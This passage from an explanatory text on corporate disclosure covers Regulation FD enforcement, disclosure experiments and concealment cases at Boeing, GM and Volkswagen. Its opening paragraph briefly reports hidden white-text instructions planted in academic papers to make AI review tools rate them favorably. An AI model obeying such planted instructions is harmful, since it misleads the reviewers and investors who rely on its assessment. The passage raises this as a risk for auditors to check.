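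Some writers already try to directly influence the AI tools that read their work. In July 2025 Nikkei found 17 academic papers with hidden instructions, some in white text, telling AI tools to review the papers favorably. A company could try the same in an investor presentation, so an auditor should check that the model receives only the text a person would see.

Cheap machine reading should still make obfuscation less profitable. In the example at the start of this section, suppose machines decode 95% of unreadable reports. Investors never pay more than 50 for a company whose report isn't decoded, so even a worthless company gains at most 2.5 on average (5% of 50) by writing unreadably. If writing unreadably costs it 3, perhaps in lost goodwill with lenders, it will write clearly. Without machines, the same company would gain far more than 3 from an unreadable report.

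But a model can't extract a fact that isn't in the report. A company that can no longer hide the loss of a customer in a 40-word sentence may write only that "customer relationships could change", or say nothing. A model can still list every risk that the company describes without a name, date or amount, so that an investor or auditor knows what to ask.

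## Checking who was told first

A company can publish an accurate, readable report and still favor some investors by giving them the news earlier. This is known in US law as selective disclosure. The unraveling argument excludes this by assuming that everyone hears the news at once.

### How companies guided favored analysts

Until 2000, many US companies discussed their results on conference calls that only analysts and large investors could join. Managers also phoned individual analysts to say whether their earnings forecasts looked too high or too low. In a 1998 survey by an association of investor relations staff, 26% of responding companies admitted to some form of selective disclosure, according to *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (1999), the SEC's proposal for a rule against the practice.

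Managers could trade early access to company news for favorable coverage. An analyst at a brokerage firm who heard about weak sales a day early could offer the firm's clients valuable information, but he might lose his access if he told them to sell the shares. The SEC cites a survey in which nearly a third of 272 large US companies said they would reduce contact with an analyst who recommended selling their shares. Of 27,700 analyst reports in October 1999, nearly 70% recommended buying and just under 1% recommended selling. Fear of losing access was only part of the reason for so few sell recommendations, because brokerage firms also wanted investment banking work from the same companies. Still, asking what a company had left out was risky for the analysts who were best placed to do it.

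Selective disclosure can move a share price before the public hears anything. Suppose a share trades at $50, but weak sales that only the company knows about make it worth $40. On Monday the finance chief tells one analyst, whose clients start selling. By Thursday, when the company publishes the figures, the price has already fallen to $44. Someone who bought from a better-informed seller at $47 on Tuesday paid $7 more than the share was worth. A 1999 study by Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Douglas Skinner found that trading volume and the average size of trades rose during closed conference calls and just after them, which suggests that large investors were acting on what they had just heard.

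It was unclear whether telling analysts first was illegal. In 1983 the Supreme Court had ruled that passing on inside information is illegal tipping only if the insider personally benefits, and a finance chief who corrects an analyst's forecast arguably doesn't. The SEC therefore addressed the problem with a disclosure rule.

### What Regulation FD requires

Regulation Fair Disclosure, or Reg FD, took effect on October 23, 2000. A company can still keep a fact from everyone, but if it tells certain investors something important, it has to tell the public too.

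The rule covers directors, executives and investor relations or public relations officers, as well as other employees and agents who regularly talk to investors or market professionals. The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), which adopted the rule, gives the example of a store manager who answers an analyst's question about business. The rule normally doesn't cover the manager's answer, but a senior official who tells an employee to leak something is responsible for the leak. Foreign companies that qualify as "foreign private issuers" are exempt.

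The eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure* covers disclosures to brokers, investment advisers, fund managers and hedge funds, and to any shareholder likely to trade on the information. It does not normally cover conversations with customers, suppliers, journalists or government agencies.

The information must be material and nonpublic. It is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important when deciding whether to invest, and nonpublic if it has not reached investors generally. The SEC refused to set a fixed list of material facts, but it named earnings, mergers and the loss of a contract as examples of what companies should check carefully. Privately telling an analyst that profits will match existing forecasts probably also breaks the rule, because the confirmation is new information.

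The deadline for publishing depends on what the speaker knew. Under the eCFR's *Definitions*, a disclosure is intentional if the speaker knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is material and nonpublic. The company must publish the information at the same time as an intentional disclosure. After an unintentional one, it must publish as soon as reasonably practicable once a senior official learns of the disclosure and recognizes its importance, and no later than 24 hours afterward or the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever comes later. It can file a Form 8-K or use another method that reaches the public broadly, such as a press release.

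| What the finance chief does | What Reg FD requires |
|---|---|
| Decides to tell a fund manager that profit will fall short of forecasts | Publish at the same time |
| Lets this slip, and realizes it on Friday after trading closes | Publish by the start of trading on Monday |
| Tells the company's lawyer | Nothing |
| Tells a fund manager who expressly agrees to keep it confidential | Nothing |
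| Tells a journalist | Nothing |

The rule also exempts certain communications during registered securities offerings. The 2000 version exempted credit rating agencies too, but the current text does not.

A confidentiality agreement can be oral, and the company can obtain it after an accidental disclosure, as long as the recipient has not yet traded or passed the information on. The public may then never learn that anyone was told. Shareholder Forum's *Private Investor* (2017) criticizes another gap, which is that a company correcting a mistake must publish the information but doesn't have to say that someone else heard it first. Outsiders therefore can't count how often this happens or check whether the same investors keep benefiting.

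### Whether companies said less in public

Brokerage firms and others warned of a "chilling effect", in which companies unsure what was material would stop talking to analysts and tell the public no more than before.

Public guidance seems to have increased instead. Frank Heflin, K.R. Subramanyam and Yuan Zhang (2003) compared the first quarters under the rule with the same quarters a year earlier and found that companies published substantially more forward-looking statements about earnings. Warren Bailey and colleagues (2003) found an increase only for the current quarter's earnings. Managers had often given this kind of guidance by phone, so some companies may just have started publishing it.

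The results for analysts' forecasts conflict. Heflin and his coauthors found no reliable change in the forecasts' accuracy or in how much they varied. Bailey and colleagues found that they varied more, and Anup Agrawal, Sahiba Chadha and Mark Chen (2006) found that they also became less accurate, especially early in the quarter. Less accurate and more varied forecasts could be a sign that the rule worked. If managers had been telling analysts what to forecast, we would expect analysts' errors to grow and vary more once they had to work it out themselves. Andreas Gintschel and Stanimir Markov (2004) found that share prices reacted 28% less to analysts' reports after the rule, which also suggests that analysts had been passing on news from managers.

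Regulation FD may have hurt small companies. Armando Gomes, Gary Gorton and Leonardo Madureira (2007) found that small companies lost about 17% of their analysts on average, while large companies gained about 7%. Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson (2013), in *Regulation FD*, reviewed the academic research and found that less information was available about small or high-technology companies, although the average company's investors were no worse informed.

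It is hard to know how much of this the rule caused. Technology shares had been falling since March 2000, and a recession began a year later. Brokerage firms had good reason to stop covering small technology companies anyway, and profits are harder to forecast in a downturn. US stock exchanges were also switching from quoting prices in fractions of a dollar to quoting them in cents. The smallest price change on a $20 share fell from 6.25 cents, or 0.31%, to 1 cent, or 0.05%, which by itself makes prices look less volatile.

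Some companies had also changed their behavior before the rule took effect. SEC officials had criticized selective disclosure in speeches since 1998, and in a February 2000 survey most companies said they were opening at least some of their calls to individual investors. A comparison of the months just before and after October 2000 would miss these earlier changes.

The exempt foreign companies offer a partial solution, because they went through the same market turmoil. Jennifer Francis, Dhananjay Nanda and Xin Wang (2006) used them as a comparison group and found that several changes researchers had attributed to the rule had also happened at these companies. However, analysts' reports became less informative for US companies relative to the foreign ones, which supports the view that the rule reduced private guidance.

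### Trading in the hour before

*Did Regulation FD Prevent Selective Disclosure?* (Campbell, Twedt and Whipple, 2016) later looked directly at trading around the Form 8-K filings that companies make specifically to comply with the rule. It measured abnormal trading volume, the volume above its usual level, in the hour before the news first became public and in the hour after. If nobody had the news early, nearly all the abnormal volume should come afterwards, but 20% of it came in the hour before.

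Early trading was heavier when the news was more important. For important bad news, the price change in the hour before also predicted the change in the hour after, so some early traders seem to have known the news in advance. Campbell and colleagues did not find this for good news or for less important news. Company insiders and large traders together accounted for about half of the abnormal volume in the hour before.

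The researchers conclude that companies were still disclosing selectively, but there are other possible explanations for the early trading. Insiders may have traded on news they already knew. Some of the filings may correct accidental disclosures, in which case we would expect early trading even at a company that follows the rule. Investors may also trade more before a scheduled presentation because they know it is coming, although that wouldn't explain why the price moved in the right direction. The journal version, *Trading Prior to the Disclosure of Material Information* (2021), mentions only trading in its title, which is the safer description.

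The filings are also an imperfect sample of important news. Companies wanted to be able to file when in doubt, so the SEC let them file without admitting that the information is material. A sample that includes many trivial filings probably understates how much early trading precedes important ones.

### Enforcement from Siebel to DraftKings

The SEC brought only 10 cases in the first seven years, according to Campbell and colleagues. Shareholder Forum counts 13 cases by May 2017, 12 of which ended in settlements with low penalties.

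The case the SEC lost was against Siebel Systems, a software company. In April 2003 its finance chief, Kenneth Goldman, told investors at private events in New York that the company's sales pipeline was growing. The SEC argued that this was more optimistic than Siebel's public statements, and pointed out that the shares rose about 8% the next day. In 2005 a federal judge dismissed the case. He found that the private remarks gave investors essentially the same information as the public ones, and criticized the SEC for examining individual words and verb tenses too closely. Company officials can therefore rephrase public information in private without much risk. But an investor who wasn't at the events could still reasonably take the price rise as a sign that those who attended had learned something.

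The SEC had a stronger case against AT&T because it concerned specific figures. In 2021 the SEC alleged that AT&T's investor relations staff had called analysts at about 20 firms in March and April 2016. Smartphone sales had fallen more than expected, and revenue was going to miss analysts' forecasts for a third quarter in a row. According to the SEC, the staff gave the analysts internal sales data, and the average forecast fell to just below the revenue AT&T then reported. AT&T replied that the figures weren't material because fewer phone sales hardly affected its profit.

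In September 2022 a judge refused to decide the case without a trial, and AT&T settled that December without admitting or denying the allegations. It paid $6.25 million, the largest penalty under the rule at the time, and three employees paid $25,000 each. AT&T took in $6.25 million in revenue about every 20 minutes in 2016, so the penalty alone would hardly deter a company of its size. The cost of nearly two years in court and the penalties for employees may deter more.

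Social media made it less clear what counts as telling the public. In July 2012 Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, wrote on Facebook that customers had watched more than a billion hours in a month. The SEC investigated but took no action, and in 2013 it said companies could announce news on social media if they had told investors which accounts to watch. In July 2023 a public relations firm for the betting company DraftKings posted on the chief executive's X and LinkedIn accounts that growth was still "really strong" in existing states. DraftKings had the posts removed within about half an hour but didn't publish the information to all investors until its earnings release a week later. It paid $200,000 in 2024 to settle the case. Deleting a post doesn't satisfy the rule, because the people who saw it still know something that others don't.

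Mistakes like this one may now matter less to the SEC. Jones Day's *SEC Enforcement In Financial Reporting And Disclosure* (2026) counts only seven accounting and disclosure cases against public companies or their executives between the change of administration in January 2025 and the end of that fiscal year, and all seven alleged intentional deception. The law firm cautions against making too much of the low count, because cases often decline temporarily when an administration changes. But the SEC also has fewer staff to investigate cases. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update* reports that the agency budgeted for 1,178 enforcement staff in fiscal 2026, down about 17% from 1,424 two years earlier.

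### What investors still learn in private meetings

Managers may still meet investors privately as long as they don't reveal anything material. Lawrence Brown and colleagues described a survey of investor relations officers in 2018 in which 70% of companies gave investors private access to senior executives. Bengtzen (2017) writes that investors spend billions of dollars on "corporate access", a service that arranges such meetings, and argues that the rule's permissive design lets these investors trade lawfully on valuable information before the public gets it.

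Investors probably learn something from these meetings, or they would not pay so much for them. David Solomon and Eugene Soltes (2015) obtained one listed company's records of its private meetings and found that investors who met its managers made better-informed trades. Other researchers have used corporate jet flights to infer where managers probably met investors, and found unusual trading and price movements around those trips.

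These findings don't prove that managers broke the rule, because an investor can combine many immaterial facts into a material conclusion, which lawyers call a "mosaic". Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's sales will beat forecasts. She then hears that its factory has added a shift, which is 1.5 times as likely at a company that will beat them as at one that won't. This raises her estimate to 60%, which may not be enough to matter to a reasonable investor. Five independent hints of that strength, including this one, would raise it from 50% to 88%.

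A company hasn't broken the rule if it didn't know that a hint would complete an investor's mosaic of information. But a finance chief who deliberately splits a sales forecast into five hints has broken the rule, because the SEC says a company can't make material information immaterial by dividing it up. The investor learns the same thing either way, so researchers can't distinguish the two cases by studying her trades.

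Private meetings could become more valuable if companies publish less often. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file reports every six months instead of every quarter. Atkins (2026) noted that companies would still decide how often to hold earnings calls. If a company also held fewer calls, investors would wait longer for public figures, and a private hint in the fourth month would be worth more.

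### Signs that someone heard first

An outsider can check whether the share price moved before public announcements. If a share falls sharply on heavy trading a day before the company reports bad news, and there was no news about its industry or competitors, someone may have known early. A single case proves little because prices often move for no obvious reason, but the same pattern before several announcements is harder to dismiss.

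Changes in analysts' forecasts can be more revealing. When many analysts cut their forecasts within a few weeks and no public news explains it, they may have heard from the company. The cuts are more suspicious if the company then narrowly beats the new average, as AT&T did. Investors should compare the results with the forecasts from before the cuts, since beating a recently lowered target isn't good news.

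A regulator or a company's own board can also ask for records of calls and meetings with investors, as Solomon and Soltes did, and compare them with trades and forecast changes. The SEC suggested in 1999 that companies record their conversations with analysts, but several commenters on the proposal thought this was impractical, and the rule doesn't require it.

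## Testing whether the audience draws the right inference

Even when everyone gets the news at the same time, unraveling fails if the audience doesn't mark down companies that stay silent. It's hard to check whether real investors do this, because researchers rarely know what a silent company was hiding. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose the hidden information themselves.

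### A game with a secret number

Jin and colleagues paid 324 people, mostly undergraduates, to play 45 rounds of a game based on the five-grade example. In each round, a computer paired the players at random and drew a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender saw the number and either reported it truthfully or left the receiver's screen blank. The receiver then guessed the number to the nearest half. Their payoffs, in points, were:

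sender: 110 − 20 × (5 − guess)^1.4

receiver: 110 − 20 × (distance between guess and number)^1.4

Whatever the true number was, a sender earned 110 points if the receiver guessed 5 and lost 29 if the receiver guessed 1. The receiver earned 110 for an exact guess. Some players kept the same role throughout and others switched at random. Only one group got feedback, seeing the true number after every round.

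| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| True average after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

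Receivers treated silence as bad news, since they guessed well below 3, the average of all the numbers. But without feedback their guesses were about half a point too high. Senders seem to have known this. In the group with fixed roles, they estimated that receivers guessed 2.27 on average after a silence, which was almost exactly right. With guesses at that level, senders did better by hiding a 2 than by reporting it.

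Receivers guessed too high because they underestimated how often senders disclosed. Without feedback, they thought senders had reported about 27% of the 2s, when the true figure was over 40%, so they imagined too many 2s among the silent. Receivers varied widely, with most close either to interpreting silence correctly or to ignoring it completely. The result held up when Jin and colleagues ran the game with 212 people at New York University, where guesses were 0.45 too high, compared with 0.48 in the matching group at Harvard.

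Repeated feedback nearly eliminated the error. In the first 15 rounds, receivers who got feedback guessed 2.19 on average after a silence, when the true average was 1.90. In the last 15, they guessed 1.50, and the true average was 1.46. Without feedback, players whose roles changed still guessed 0.42 too high at the end, and those with fixed roles did not improve.

### When the sender picks the evidence

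Feedback was less effective in a later experiment on selective presentation. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) had 414 students play a game with an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. The urn held balls lettered A to D, of which 45% were As if the urn was red and only 10% if it was yellow. The sender saw the urn's color and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver one or three of them. The receiver estimated how likely the urn was to be red, and the sender earned more the higher the estimate.

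Suppose the sender can show one ball and always shows the best one. If she drew only one ball and it is an A, there is an 82% chance that the urn is red. If she picked it from ten balls, the chance is 60%. If she picked it from fifty, the chance is only about 50%, because fifty draws from even a yellow urn almost always include at least one A.

Receivers adjusted in the right direction, answering on average 82% to an A from a sender with one ball and 64% to an A from a sender with fifty. Part of the gap between 64% and 50% was justified, because some senders with a yellow urn held back their As, apparently to avoid misleading anyone. Farina and colleagues allowed for this by comparing receivers' answers with what the senders' actual behavior implied. Receivers who saw one ball out of fifty were still about 10 points too optimistic, roughly the same error as receivers made when a sender with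 one ball showed nothing.

Selection did more damage overall because it was more common. Senders with one ball hid it about a third of the time, while senders with ten or fifty almost always found a good one to show.

These results come from the last 15 of 30 rounds, and every player saw the urn's true color after every round. Players probably learned less from this feedback than in Jin and colleagues' game because the evidence was noisy. A receiver who puts the chance of a red urn at 64% when the right answer is 54% will often see a red urn and feel confirmed.

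Receivers also struggle when a company discloses one fact and omits another. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could disclose two attributes. They expected receivers to be more suspicious of a missing attribute when the other was disclosed, but the receivers weren't. A customer who gets a supplier's delivery record but not its defect rate should remember that the supplier could have sent both.

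### Salad dressing and films

Outside the laboratory, silence also seems only partly informative. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) used supermarket scanner data to study salad dressings before and after a US law made nutrition labels mandatory in 1994. When labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the fattier dressings did not. A shopper could therefore infer that an unlabeled dressing was not low in fat. But the unlabeled dressings still varied widely in fat content, and sales of the fattest ones fell significantly once they had to carry a label.

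The fall in sales doesn't prove that shoppers had been naive. Suppose half the unlabeled dressings had 8 grams of fat per serving and the other half had 18. A shopper who correctly assumed an average of 13 would still buy less of the fattier kind once she could tell them apart. The stronger evidence against full unraveling is that makers of the lower-fat unlabeled dressings did not add labels. They may have believed that shoppers weren't treating a missing label as a bad sign.

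Film studios usually show a film to critics before its release but sometimes withhold it. In *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied about 1,300 films released widely in the United States. The withheld films tended to be worse, but they earned roughly 10% to 30% more at the US box office than otherwise similar films. Jin and colleagues cite the study as evidence that audiences did not fully infer lower quality from the withholding.

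Studios choose which films to withhold from critics, so some of this difference may come from films whose fans ignore reviews. But an earlier version of the study, with fewer films, found no such gain in foreign markets or DVD sales, where people could already read reviews by the time of release. That suggests the missing reviews misled some of the audience.

### Good companies that stay silent

Audiences can also be too skeptical of silence, because some companies stay silent when their news is very good. Harbaugh and To's earlier example, in which nobody showed an easy-to-earn certificate, has a variant in which only the best and worst companies stay silent. Quality again lies between 0 and 1, and a company can prove only that its quality is at least 0.4. The audience's private impression is now a better guide to which companies are excellent. It is favorable 73% of the time for a company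 of quality 0.9, but only 6% of the time for one of quality 0.4.

Harbaugh and To find an equilibrium in which companies between 0.4 and 0.87 show the certificate. Those above 0.87 don't, because showing it would group them with merely decent companies, and they can rely on their reputation instead. We can work out from this what silence implies:

| What the audience has heard | Expected quality of a silent company |
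|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.38 |
| Good things | 0.90 |
| Bad things | 0.24 |

About a quarter of the silent companies are the best ones. An outsider who assumes the worst would badly misjudge them, but could avoid the mistake by first asking customers or former employees.

Harbaugh and To show that if the audience expects little of a company, even an easily earned certificate can be good news, and then every company that has one shows it. Modesty is therefore a poor explanation for silence from a company with a bad reputation.

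Some real companies seem to behave this way. In *Silence is Safest*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post about their own research, Philip Bond and Yao Zeng cite evidence that top business schools were the least likely to publicize their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings also tended not to display them. Bond and Zeng take these findings as support for a different theory, in which a company doesn't know what its audience wants. But restaurants know that diners want a clean kitchen, so modesty seems a better explanation for their silence.

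### When nobody is sure what counts as good news

Bond and Zeng's theory applies to facts that people judge differently. Suppose companies score from 0 to 100 on spending to cut emissions. Half of investors like high spending, so a company that scores 90 is worth 90 to them. The other half dislike it and value the same company at 10. The company doesn't know which kind of investor it will face.

If a company that scores 90 discloses, it gets either 90 or 10. Suppose it would get 45 from either kind of investor by staying silent, which is the average of 50 less 5 because investors dislike the uncertainty. A company that cares only about the average payoff would disclose, since that gives it 50 on average. But if its managers are risk-averse enough to value the gamble at 40, they stay silent. A company that scores 60 risks much less by disclosing, because it gets either 60 or 40. With the same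 risk aversion, companies between 20 and 80 disclose and those at the extremes stay silent.

Bond and Zeng (2022), in *Silence is safest*, use risk aversion to explain why some companies don't publish earnings breakdowns, executive pay or environmental and social performance when their audiences are diverse. Silence then suggests that the figure is extreme, but not whether it is high or low. The explanation is most convincing when a surprise could seriously hurt the company or its managers.

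Extreme news can also stay hidden when the facts matter less to the sender's preferences than to the audience's, as Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2024) find in *Voluntary disclosure of verifiable information with general preferences and information endowment uncertainty*. By contrast, they find that managers whose preferred share price closely follows the company's true value withhold moderate news.

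Investors may also not know what managers are trying to achieve, a case Einhorn (2007) considers in *Voluntary disclosure under uncertainty about the reporting objective*. Managers usually want a high share price, but they may want the company to look weak if they plan to buy it themselves or are asking a union to accept lower wages.

Suppose company values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, every company knows its value and can prove it for free, and a fifth of companies want to look weak. Investors then price a silent company at 33.3. Companies that want to look strong hide values below that price, and those that want to look weak hide values above it. A third of the silent companies have values above 33.3, averaging 66.7. If half of all companies want to look weak, the price of a silent company is 50, the average for all companies, and investors can't tell from silence which kind of news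 a company is hiding.

An outsider should therefore first work out whether the company wants to look strong or weak. A company about to sell new shares almost certainly wants to look strong. But when managers have just offered to buy out the other shareholders, silence about a promising new product is more suspicious than silence about a weak one.

### Whether professional investors do better

Students playing for about $27 may be a poor guide to how fund managers behave, since fund managers have more practice and much more money at stake. Some experiments support this objection. Jin and colleagues describe a 1989 study by Robert Forsythe, Mark Isaac and Thomas Palfrey in which buyers bid against each other for items whose quality the seller could disclose or hide. The prices and quality of the undisclosed items both fell, as the unraveling argument predicts.

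Higher stakes alone don't seem to improve receivers' guesses. When Jin and colleagues raised the stakes tenfold for one more guess, receivers lost 9% of the best payoff they could have expected, compared with 11% before, a difference that was not statistically significant. A single guess can show whether people try harder, but not whether higher stakes would help them learn more over time. What people learn through practice may also not carry over well to new situations. In a 2018 experiment by Ying Xue Li and Burkhard Schipper, players had trouble applying what they had learned when the range of possible values changed.

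Share prices can't easily show whether investors interpret a company's silence correctly. The estimates of withheld earnings guidance mostly assume that investors do, so they can't test it. Professionals do miss things, and Baxter's share price hardly moved for two months after the company reworded its warning about infusion pumps.

The objection is most convincing when the truth comes out quickly. An analyst who follows 20 companies sees many missing forecasts, and within months she learns what each company earned. This feedback is close to what worked in the laboratory. She gets almost no such practice with withheld safety studies, which may stay hidden for decades, and her experience with earnings does little to help her judge them.

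### Using past silences as the benchmark

An outsider can create this feedback by looking up what earlier silent companies were withholding. The right benchmark for a silent company is the average true value among past companies that stayed silent on the same question. The average across all companies is too favorable, and the worst possible value is usually too harsh.

The right guess about a silent sender's number is the average among silent senders, which can be calculated from Jin and colleagues' results for fixed roles. Out of 100 senders with each number, about 89 hid a 1, 58 hid a 2, 18 hid a 3, 6 hid a 4 and 3 hid a 5. That makes 174 silent senders, whose numbers add up to 298, so the average is 1.7. A receiver who used the average of all numbers would guess 3, and one who relied on the unraveling argument would guess 1.

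Giving people the relevant data does not ensure that they draw the right inference. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed the players whose roles changed how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number. The players could have used these figures to work out the average withheld number, but they had to do the calculation themselves. Over five more rounds, their guesses after silence did not fall.

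The past cases also have to be representative. Suppose a retailer asks its suppliers for their accident rates and some refuse. If the retailer later learns the rates only of those whose accidents made the news, it will overestimate the rates of the others that refused. It should inspect a random sample of the suppliers that refused, or use figures that all of them later had to report. A new labeling law can provide such figures, as one did for salad dressing.

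The benchmark needs updating as the audience learns. In the game with feedback, the true average after silence fell from 1.90 to 1.46 as receivers became more skeptical and senders disclosed more. If a retailer starts to penalize suppliers for refusing to answer, it should expect the better ones to answer and the ones that still refuse to be worse than its old records suggest.

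## Finding out what a company kept from its regulator

Unlike investors, a regulator that approves products can demand a particular test, inspect the factory and refuse approval until the applicant answers. Unraveling should therefore work well for any question the regulator asks. But the applicant knows its own product far better, so the regulator often depends on the applicant to learn what to ask about.

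A regulator also can't discount an application the way investors discount a share. Suppose 100 companies each apply for approval of a machine, and 10 of them know of a dangerous fault that no required test would find. None of them reports a fault. Investors who suspected this might pay 10% less for every company's shares, but the regulator can only approve a machine or refuse it. Refusing them all would block 90 sound machines, so the regulator approves them all, and the 10 companies lose nothing by staying silent.

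Companies usually have a duty to report hazards they discover after approval. Most have nothing to report in a given month, so the regulator learns little from any one company's silence.

### When concealment pays

As with forgery, a company gains by concealing a fact if

G > p × L,

where G is its gain from approval or delay, p is the chance of discovery, and L is what it then loses in fines, compensation and sales.

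Suppose reporting a fault would delay a product by a year and cost the company $60 million. If the chance of discovery is 20% and the penalty is $200 million, the expected penalty is $40 million, so the company expects to lose less by concealing the fault. To prevent this, the regulator has to raise the penalty above $300 million or the chance of discovery above 30%. A penalty that comes late deters less, because at a discount rate of 8%, $300 million in ten years is worth $139 million today.

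A company that has already concealed the fault has even less reason to disclose it. Confessing would cost it $200 million for certain, compared with an expected $40 million if it stays silent. The regulator could cut the penalty to $30 million for companies that come forward. But if companies knew about the discount in advance, they would conceal the fault, gain $60 million and then confess for $30 million. The discount therefore works best as an unexpected, one-time offer.

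Shareholders bear the cost of the fine, but the person who decides to stay silent may be an employee. If his bonus depends on launching on time and he expects to leave before anyone finds out, even a billion-dollar fine on the company may not deter him.

### Boeing's flight-control software

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and in certain sharp turns at high speed its nose tended to rise. Boeing added MCAS, software that automatically pushes the nose down. In 2015 Boeing told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that MCAS could activate only in those turns, which airline pilots don't normally make. Boeing then extended MCAS to nearly the whole speed range, including takeoff and landing speeds.

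Boeing admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) that its chief technical pilot noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator on November 15, 2016. He messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Their team was responsible for giving all relevant information to the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. Boeing wanted that group to require only a few hours on a computer or tablet, because simulator training would have cost its customers much more.

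Boeing had told the FAA staff who check airworthiness about the change to MCAS, but not the FAA's training group. A week after the simulator session, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the training group to leave MCAS out of its report because it was "outside normal operating envelope". That had been true of the original design. The group agreed, and the pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS.

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The training group then learned how widely MCAS could activate. An Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed another 157 people. In both cases, a single faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing did not give the FAA the pilots' messages until October 2019, months after giving them to prosecutors.

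Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States in January 2021, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company improved its compliance program. In May 2024 they decided it had not done enough. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal, and in May 2025 the Justice Department made a new agreement without a conviction. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors cited the risk of an acquittal, which was real because a jury had acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

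O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, although he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Newsmax, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and refused in May to reconsider (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, case page). Paul Cassell, a lawyer for some of the families, objects that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now found it too late (The Volokh Conspiracy, *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, 2026).

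Boeing's criminal fines came to $487.2 million, exactly twice the $243.6 million it had saved by avoiding simulator training. The fines alone would deter concealment only if the chance of discovery were above 50%. Boeing also agreed to pay about $2.7 billion in compensation to airlines and victims' families. The total is about 13 times the saving, enough to deter concealment if the chance of discovery is above 8%. But Boeing owed the compensation because two planes crashed, and an employee who was sure MCAS was safe would not have expected Boeing to owe any.

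### General Motors' ignition switch

The ignition switch in some General Motors (GM) cars could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and could disable the airbags. Engineers knew before production began in 2002 that the switch turned too easily. GM later hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to investigate. He told the Senate that the engineers who studied the stalls in 2004 and 2005 did not consider them a safety issue, because they did not understand that the airbags would fail (Valukas, 2014, *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*).

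By the spring of 2012, GM investigators, some supervisors and some lawyers knew that a defective ignition switch could stop airbags from deploying. US rules gave GM five days to report a safety defect, but it took about 20 months, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*). In the meantime, GM staff kept the investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process, and at least twice assured the regulator that the company handled safety problems promptly. For about a year, GM also certified used cars with the switch as safe.

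GM's own investigators spent years unable to explain why newer cars had fewer accidents, because the engineer who had approved the switch authorized a stronger version in 2006 without changing the part number. When a safety engineer asked him in 2009 whether the switch had changed, he said it had not, according to Fortune (2014). He later told investigators that he did not remember changing it. An expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer discovered the change in 2013 by taking old and new switches apart and comparing them. GM took another ten months to order a recall.

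GM paid $900 million in 2015 under a deferred prosecution agreement, and no individual was charged at the time. PropertyCasualty360 (2015) links the switch to at least 124 deaths, while prosecutors wrote that GM had acknowledged 15. The higher figure matches the number of death claims GM's compensation fund accepted.

The regulator could have found the defect earlier. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), an advocacy group, argues that death and injury reports GM had to file showed the problem as early as 2004. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal crash suggested that the switch position had kept the airbags from inflating, and the regulator had a copy.

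### Volkswagen's emissions software

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognized official emissions tests, partly from the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during a test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. US law banned software that defeated the pollution controls and required Volkswagen to describe any software that changed them, but Volkswagen left this software out of its applications to the regulator.

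In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on the road, in a study for a nonprofit group. The two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the legal limit, while the BMW mostly stayed within it. When regulators asked why, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It recalled the cars in December 2014 and later admitted that employees had used the recall to make the software better at recognizing tests.

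California's air regulator retested the cars and still found high emissions. Regulators then threatened to withhold approval of the 2016 models. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed his managers' instructions and told California officials the truth, and the company formally admitted it in September. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties. The scandal has cost it more than €30 billion worldwide.

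### DuPont's findings on PFOA

DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon in West Virginia. In 1981 the company found PFOA in the blood of a baby born to one of its workers, which showed that the chemical could pass from mother to fetus. That year it also learned that a study by its supplier, 3M, had found eye defects in unborn rats. In the mid-1980s it found PFOA in local drinking water.

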